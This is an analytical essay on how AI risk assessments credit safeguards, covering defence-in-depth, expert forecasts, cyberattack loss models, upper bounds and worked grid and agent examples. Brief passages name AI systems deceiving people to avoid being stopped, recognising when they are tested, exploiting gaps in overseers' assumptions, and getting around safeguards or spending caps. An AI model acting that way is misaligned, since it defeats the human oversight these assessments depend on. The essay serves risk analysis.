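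Testing a system with and without a control shows how much the control helps. Suppose harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate falls from 30 percent to 1.25 percent, a reduction of 96 percent. If the assessor instead compares the highest plausible rate with the control to the lowest plausible rate without it, the reduction is only 59 percent. A cautious assessor can therefore give the control partial credit, rather than full credit or none, provided the two sets of tests differ only in the control.

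Monitoring stops a failure only if it detects the failure, someone acts in time, and the action contains it. In Srivastava's illustration, detection succeeds 70 to 90 percent of the time, and each of the other two steps succeeds 60 to 80 percent of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded. Monitoring then stops 25 to 58 percent of failures. Monitoring may not help even this much in a severe case, because a burst of simultaneous failures can overwhelm the people responding.

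Srivastava's advice on evidence is sensible, but every number here is invented, and nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

### Prevention, response and resilience

For threats to humanity as a whole, protection extends well beyond the controls on one system. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide it into layers. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from reaching a global scale, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all of them to fail:

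P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails | prevention fails) × P(resilience fails | both fail)

With invented probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the probability of extinction is 0.001. An analyst who gives resilience no credit gets 0.02, which is the probability of a global catastrophe rather than of extinction. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction, so it makes sense to work on whichever is cheapest to halve. The later probabilities are conditional because a disaster that gets through one layer may also have weakened the next.

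Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar separation for AI. They use one variable for weak safeguards before and during a catastrophe, and another, *Q*, for the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss once a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation has happened. A permanent loss could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or the end of any meaningful human influence over the future. The total probability of such a loss is:

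P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The last term allows for people gradually handing over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, without any sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates. If the probability of a catastrophe were 1 percent, *Q* were 0.9 and the last term were 0.05 percent, the total would be 0.15 percent. With no credit for survival or recovery after a catastrophe, the total would be 1.05 percent.

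*Q* can fall without humanity becoming less resilient if new safeguards prevent a larger share of the recoverable catastrophes than of the unrecoverable ones. Portable generators similarly changed the mix of accidents at the NRC's reference reactor.

The simplest response to a dangerous AI system is to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this often works, but point out that other copies may keep running and that people may already have acted on the system's output. An operator may also hesitate if a hospital or power grid depends on the system. The credit given to an off switch should therefore depend on whether anyone would notice the problem in time, who has the authority to act, and whether essential services have an independent fallback. A hospital could test its fallback by running without the system for a day.

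RAND, an American research organisation, studied the final layer in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate warming of the climate. People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. RAND's researchers thought extinction through nuclear war was unlikely but could not rule out the other two routes. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that goal, gain control of important physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and deceive people to avoid being stopped.

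This is a good argument for treating extinction as much less likely than a global catastrophe. It gives little reason to think that the catastrophe itself is unlikely, or that a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive is. The need for human maintenance will also protect people less as robots become able to do more of the work.

### Expert forecasts with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated severity only for risks on which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters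 per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

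Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The number of risks with at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5, but all 24 still had a probability of at least 5 percent. The table shows four of the risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
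| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts compared additional mitigation with business as usual, which includes whatever organisations already do to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation brief, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary tests. The catastrophe probabilities fell most for some of the risks that started highest. This could be because those risks are easier to reduce, because work on them is already under way, or because they had further to fall, and the study can't show which.

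The answers also combine the effects of prevention, response and recovery. An expert who lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent may have expected fewer attacks, or the same number of attacks with faster containment. The mean score is even harder to interpret because the levels are far from evenly spaced. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 casualties, while "severe" harm could mean up to a million deaths. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from catastrophic to substantial lowers the mean by 0.2, and so does moving 20 points from minor to negligible. The probabilities of catastrophe are therefore more informative than the fall in the mean.

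Those probabilities may be too high. Specialists in AI risk chose to take part, and earlier studies found that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than generalist forecasters with good records do. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because one catastrophe could belong to several categories.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answers were:

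| Situation | Yearly probability |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and AI models that developers keep under their control and protect against attempts to bypass refusals. On these figures, they remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds to the risk, or about 92 percent. The question named these measures, so readers can check whether they are in place, which they can't do for "pragmatic" mitigation. If a model of this ability had freely available weights, only the screening would remain.

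A forecaster answering this question already gives some credit to doctors and public health agencies, because an outbreak that they contain at 500 deaths doesn't count. But the estimates don't show how far an epidemic's death toll might exceed 100,000, or whether the safeguards would reduce it.

### What cyberattack models assume about defenders

Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to begin with records of past cases. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, built nine models of them, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. Each multiplies four factors:

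yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For the baseline without AI, the modellers used historical data and expert review. Ordinary defences therefore count, because they have already made past attacks fail. The assumed victims vary a great deal:

| Attack | Assumed victims and their defences |
| --- | --- |
| Invoice fraud by an amateur | Small and medium-sized businesses, regional banks |
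| Data theft with bought passwords | Small and medium-sized organisations, such as clinics and law firms |
| Phishing to steal and sell passwords | Businesses at level 1 of a security maturity scale, level 2 in some areas |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies |
| Ransomware, small target | Businesses at level 1, level 2 in some areas |
| Ransomware, large target | Companies at level 2, level 3 in some areas |
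| Sabotage of a regional power utility | Compliant on paper but vulnerable in practice |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | Heavier defences, of uneven quality |
| Espionage by a leading state | Targets of interest to states, such as government and defence bodies |

The modellers then estimated how AI would change the four factors. They assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They also gave no credit for new measures defenders might take in response, because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster.

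Both omissions can matter. Suppose that attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the total loss is $500 million. AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8 percent, which increases the loss to $1.6 billion. If defenders then also use AI and cut the success rate to 4 percent, the loss is $800 million, and AI has added $300 million instead of $1.1 billion. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could also multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI.

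With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine risk models. They fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, probably in part because of how the modellers obtained the estimates. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one model, ransomware against small businesses. For the rest, the modellers had a language model play five invented experts, and it sometimes predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. In the one model both groups assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in loss, in some cases more than ten times as large. The language model's estimates may therefore be too low, but the risk models also omit defenders' response, which raises the results, and nobody knows which error is larger.

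The models also include a case in which AI can do every task in the two cybersecurity tests they rely on, and estimated losses are higher still. This case is probably now the more relevant one because AI has improved so much since 2025.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on the same approach but give credit for restricting access. They multiply the harm from AI by a factor that is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service, lower if only approved customers can, and possibly above 1 if the weights are public. If a model that anyone could use through the developer's service would add $10 billion a year to losses, a factor of 0.2 for approved customers would reduce that to $2 billion. If the true factor were 0.6, the added losses would be $6 billion. They say that the evidence for these factors is weaker than for anything else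 in their risk model, and that all their values are illustrative.

They give defenders no credit for using AI, which pushes the estimate up. But they hold the damage from each successful attack constant, which would make the estimate too low if AI helped attackers do more damage. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too limited to support any quantitative threshold.

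*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that AI models have carried out multi-step attacks by themselves on practice networks with no active defenders. A success rate from such a network can't go directly into a risk model, because a real security team might notice the intruder and lock it out. The report adds that models can't yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves, although OpenAI's experts have watched Astra take control of a well-protected operating system. Running the same attack with and without a security team on duty would measure how much credit the team should get.

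### Severity bands and credit that expires

Many AI risks have no past cases from which to estimate a probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, "PRA for AI", in which assessors trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and the severity of each harm in coarse bands, which might each span a factor of ten, instead of choosing exact numbers.

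Severity bands avoid false precision, but they can hide or exaggerate a safeguard's effect. Suppose that one band runs from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. A safeguard that reduces the expected toll from 6,000 to 3,000 leaves the harm in the same band, while one that reduces it from 1,200 to 900 moves it down a band, even though the first saves ten times as many lives.

Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, because a wrong assumption about mitigations can invalidate a whole assessment. Readers should look in these notes for which existing safeguards the assessor counted. Recording two bands for each harm, one without the safeguards and one with them, would be clearer still.

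Even well-supported credit may not last. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can find new ways to fail and that further training changes their behaviour, so a measured failure rate may soon be out of date. Under Srivastava's rules, each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on. In the refund example, a small correction to the agent's instructions would leave all the test results valid, but a major change to the AI model would invalidate the evidence that over-limit refunds don't go through. The operator would then have to repeat the tests before crediting the control again.

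## Whether pessimistic assumptions bound the harm from AI failures

A pessimistic estimate is an upper bound if it includes every important accident path, if each assumption can only raise the result, if the model holds at the scale of the accident, and if the inputs are at least as bad as the true values. The 1946 analysis of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere came close to meeting these conditions, partly because air behaves the same way every year. The conditions are harder to meet for AI systems, because the systems change every few months and people keep finding new uses for them.

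### Accident paths that nobody has listed

A risk model that covers only some of the ways AI can do harm may underestimate the total harm, even if it uses pessimistic assumptions for each one it covers. Suppose there are ten ways, each with an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An analyst who knows of three and doubles the estimate for each reports $6 billion, when the true total is $10 billion.

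Jackson and colleagues discussed this problem at a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. Nobody has an objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Cybersecurity has a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, but nothing comparable exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Near misses in AI are poorly documented, so there are few operating records in which to find paths to harm that the scenarios omit.

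Wisakanto and colleagues offer a framework for searching systematically for possible harms. Assessors take one property of an AI system, such as a skill, an area of knowledge or access to a tool. They raise it to its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also start from a harm and work backwards. Since some harms need a combination of properties, assessors examine pairs as well. With thirty properties, a team could examine all 435 pairs, but there are 4,060 groups of three. For these larger groups, the framework relies mainly on threats already known or imagined.

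Unlike the lithium-7 that the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked, an AI system might deliberately exploit gaps in its overseers' assumptions. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that a system with aims its developers didn't intend may favour harmful actions that nobody has imagined, because its overseers have prepared for the others.

### What to assume about the AI itself

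The pessimistic assumption about a pump is usually that it fails, but an AI system can do harm by failing or by succeeding. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from systems that are very good at something people don't want. Assuming that an AI system gets everything wrong is pessimistic for a medical adviser but optimistic for a hacking tool. The most dangerous system may be good at some tasks and bad at others. For example, it may plan well but overlook side effects. To get an upper bound on harm, the analyst would have to find the worst combination of strengths and weaknesses.

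An analysis that leaves out a safeguard can also leave out the harm the safeguard causes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe such a safeguard in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email can't easily tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Access to the user's personal information could help it judge, but would give thieves another way to steal that information. If an analyst gives this safeguard no credit and drops it from the event tree, the analysis omits the risk of theft too.

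A pessimistic estimate may also raise the real risk through the policy it supports. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers train their own. This argument is more convincing for state-backed attackers than for lone criminals, who have to use whatever models other people release.

### Later models and larger deployments

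Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe one attack path against defenders who never change. Real attackers and defenders adjust to each other during an attack and from month to month. The workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought an update should follow major changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack.

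A modest improvement in an AI system can change a result greatly. Suppose an attack has five steps and the system completes each one half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). A newer system that completes each step 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 33 percent of attacks, more than ten times as often.

Even the 3 percent may be far too low, because abilities tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If success at one step always comes with success at the others, the first system completes the whole attack 50 percent of the time. Most current risk models still assume independence, and the number of possible correlations between pairs grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 45 among ten. An analyst who only wants an upper bound can skip estimating these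 correlations and use the success rate of the hardest step, which is 50 percent here.

### Tests that miss an ability

The Department of Energy takes its bounding values for airborne powder from the pessimistic end of experimental results. An AI system's best test score can't be used this way, because it is only a lower bound on the system's ability. Wisakanto and colleagues expect testers to miss something in most cases. Participants in the workshop added that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested and that developers may not report everything they find.

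An analyst could instead assume that the AI succeeds at everything. This puts an upper bound on the probabilities, which can't exceed 1. But SaferAI's cyberattack models also depend on the number of attackers, how many attempts they make and how much damage they do, which have no maximum. Raising the chance of success from 5 percent to 100 percent makes the estimated loss 20 times higher, but the estimate could still be too low if automation lets attackers make a thousand times as many attempts.

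### Limited controllers and general-purpose agents

An engineer can bound the harm from a confined controller from measurements of the equipment around it, such as the width of the pipe that feeds a tank. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that engineers understand the limits of the damage from a catastrophic rocket failure, while the harm from advanced AI is potentially unbounded.

A general-purpose agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, has no stock of dangerous material that an analyst could weigh. Its reach depends on its accounts and tools, the people it can persuade and the other programs it can start, and each of these may give it access to more. The finite number of people and amount of money in the world do limit the harm, but that bound is too loose to be useful, as is one that assumes someone inhales all the powder in a plutonium store.

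More useful bounds on harm have to come from restrictions on the agent, such as a cap on its spending or on the number of copies. The Department of Energy similarly accepts limits on how much material a facility may hold. But a spending cap is itself a safeguard, and it works only if the agent can't get around it. An analyst can therefore reach a usable bound for a general-purpose agent only by assuming that at least one restriction holds.

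### Failures that also disable recovery

Some AI failures could damage the services people would need afterwards. Wisakanto and colleagues include AI-caused failures of the power grid and emergency response among their hazards. Carpenter and colleagues warn that damage to power and transport would spread to financial markets, and that discovering one new method of attack may lead to several attacks in a row.

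Suppose a company restores its systems from backups after 95 percent of ordinary breakdowns. If one severe AI failure in five also destroys the backups, and the usual rate applies to the rest, recovery succeeds after only 76 percent of severe AI failures (0.8 × 0.95), and the chance that it fails rises from 5 to 24 percent. An attacker would make this worse, because someone who wants a ransom has good reason to destroy the backups first.

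This possibility justifies refusing credit for recovery that depends on the failed system. A hospital whose emergency schedule runs on the same AI model as its ordinary one should assume that both will be lost. It can more reasonably rely on paper records and staff who practise using them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when many applications rely on the same model, one weakness can affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Refusing credit for all recovery because some might fail makes less sense when an analyst can check what each kind depends on.

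### Refusing credit when harm is irreversible

The main argument for giving unproven safeguards no credit is that nobody can correct a mistaken estimate after an irreversible harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a related tradition, which draws on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines and treats some risks as intolerable however carefully people manage them. They also suggest that setting or enforcing a limit on risk may require upper-bound estimates, while choosing between safeguards may not.

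It is hard to decide what counts as proof that a safeguard works. A long run of tests without a failure supports only limited credit, and only against the kinds of attack the testers tried. If nothing short of certainty earns credit, every safeguard gets zero, and the estimate is the same for a careful developer as for a reckless one. Under a more workable rule, which Srivastava proposes, a safeguard would get no credit until it had passed specified tests, and then only as much as those tests support.

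### Resilience without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe. They argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

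Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if further evidence might show that its true probability is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty, but more observation is unlikely to settle a 10 percent forecast of nuclear war within a decade. They consider catastrophe from an AI system that acts against its users' or developers' intentions the most speculative risk they discuss. They prefer to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm, through measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and stronger defences, which would help whether or not the more extreme fears are justified.

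But their argument also implies that if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can estimate how much resilience reduces it. Resilience can still be worth paying for, but an analyst who needs a number can't use the argument to justify giving resilience a particular amount of credit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to require AI systems to perform reliably in minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which expects much faster progress, replies that the most aggressive users, not the most careful ones, will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that this happened largely without their institutions' involvement. A risk assessment that counts on gradual, supervised adoption should therefore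 check whether adoption is happening that way.

Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still finds that the policy conclusions may be correct, because it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while their adversaries speed up. People can therefore agree to build up defences even if they disagree about how large the danger is.

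Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Analysts should therefore credit only the defences that exist, not those a sensible government would build. The essay also opposes "extraordinary" interventions, whose first characteristic, as quoted by the commentator Stephen Downes, is that they restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. That objection is reasonable when society can repair the harm, but restrictions meant to prevent irreversible harm have to be in place before the harm is demonstrated.

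### Rough estimates and what specialists dispute

SaferAI and the developers of PRA for AI prefer a rough estimate to an unqualified worst case or no number at all. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately cover many risks in less detail, which they defend as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". According to Jackson and colleagues, SaferAI's researchers want firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probabilities for everything else. Assessors could then still refuse credit in the gravest cases, but someone would have to decide which cases those are.

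The main weakness of these estimates is that nobody can check them properly. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent such catastrophes. Researchers can still test individual steps in a model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's assumption.

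Some of the workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data. Others worried about using language models in place of human experts, as SaferAI did for most of its estimates. One problem is circularity, since an AI system would be helping to judge how dangerous systems like itself are. Many participants still wanted to test the idea because suitable experts are scarce.

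There was more agreement that the field needs several models. If safeguard A would save $10 billion and safeguard B $4 billion under one model, but $1 billion and $300 million under another, A ranks higher in both even though the estimates of its value differ tenfold. The ranking can help an official choose between safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is below a limit. The models' agreement is also weak evidence for the ranking if both leave out the same existing defence, since that omission can reverse a ranking.

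### Imagining scenarios first

Carpenter and colleagues think risk analysts should start by having people write detailed scenarios, because an analyst can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. They cite a precedent from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the wind direction and the amount of explosive.

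For AI, one group would write a scenario, and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would combine and publish the results, then start another round. Each round moves an event from the unimagined to the imagined. If analysts who skip this exercise notice only a fraction π of the imagined risk, they underestimate the average yearly loss by:

(1 − π) × events per year × average loss per event

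Suppose an event happens once every 50 years on average and causes an average loss of $50 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If pessimistic assumptions account for a quarter of that loss (π = 0.25), they miss $750 million a year.

Keeping the two groups separate is meant to stop a vivid story from seeming likely just because it is vivid. It won't help if the insurance specialists are as frightened as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues accept that one exaggerated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology. They want scenarios to include points at which someone could intervene, and say that any worst case should account for humanity's likely best response. So they would not automatically refuse credit for mitigation.

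Their total isn't an upper bound, because it excludes scenarios no one has thought of. Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many are missing. If one team lists 20 scenarios and the other 15, with 10 on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30, of which the two teams together have found 25. Teams with the same blind spots would have more overlap, which would make their lists look more complete than they are.

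### A failed grid controller

Suppose an AI controller balances electricity supply and demand in a region that uses 2,000 megawatts. Once every ten years it fails and blacks out the whole region. Operators restore power by hand within 6 hours in nine cases out of ten. Otherwise, crews from neighbouring regions restore it within 72 hours. Using the full 6 or 72 hours gives these results:

| Assumption | Average loss per blackout (megawatt-hours) | Average loss per year (megawatt-hours) |
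| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual backup works 90% of the time | 25,200 | 2,520 |
| Manual backup works 50% of the time, because it shares software with the controller | 78,000 | 7,800 |
| No credit for manual backup | 144,000 | 14,400 |
| No credit for manual backup or neighbouring crews | No limit | No limit |

The controller can't black out more than its own region, but nothing similar limits how long the blackout lasts. Even a very pessimistic analyst has to assume that somebody eventually restores the power. The analyst also has to check whether the manual backup could do harm, for example if operators cause a second blackout by reconnecting too many customers at once.

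The operator can test this backup by running the grid without the controller for a few hours each year, so there is little reason never to give it credit in the assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience fits this case well. Records of past blackouts would also support a modelled estimate.

Those records could still miss a failure that affects many regions at once. Suppose ten neighbouring regions buy the same controller and one faulty update stops it in all ten. Each region then needs its own crews and can't send them to help the others. If restoration takes ten days, each region loses 480,000 megawatt-hours, more than three times the supposed upper bound. Drills in a single region would not reveal this problem, but a scenario writer might find it by asking where the crews come from.

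### A widely copied agent

Suppose 2 million people use copies of the same AI agent to answer email and pay bills. Each copy has a 1 percent chance per year of making a serious mistake, which costs its user $500 on average. If the copies fail independently, they make about 20,000 serious mistakes a year, costing about $10 million, and both totals vary little from year to year.

If a tenth of each copy's risk comes from faulty updates that affect every copy, such an update happens about once in 1,000 years and costs $1 billion at once. The average yearly cost is still $10 million. An assessor who used only records of individual mistakes could put both that average and the cost of a single mistake in the right band and still miss the possibility of losing $1 billion in a day.

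The developer can pause every copy remotely. If it does this after 5 percent have made the mistake, the loss is $50 million. An analyst who assumes no pause reports $1 billion, but that isn't an upper bound. The average loss of $500 comes from ordinary mistakes, after which a bank can often reverse the payment. Banks may not cope with 2 million claims in one day, and if the average loss rises to $5,000, the total is $10 billion. The copies can also email people who don't use the agent, so the number of victims could exceed 2 million.

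Restrictions would give a firmer limit. If a separate payment server stops each copy from spending more than $1,000 without its user's approval, direct payments can't exceed $2 billion. If the developer also sends each update to 1 percent of copies a day before the rest, a faulty update reaches 20,000 copies and the limit falls to $20 million, provided the fault appears within that day. Both figures assume that the safeguards work, which is fairly easy to test. Neither figure includes the harm that the agent could do by email, which the developer could estimate only after imagining scenarios.

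Using several different agents would also add resilience here. With four equally popular agents that share no software, a faulty update to one would affect 500,000 users and cost $250 million at the original $500 each. Faulty updates would be four times as frequent, so the average loss would stay the same. The change would still be worthwhile if banks could reverse most of the payments because each failure was smaller.
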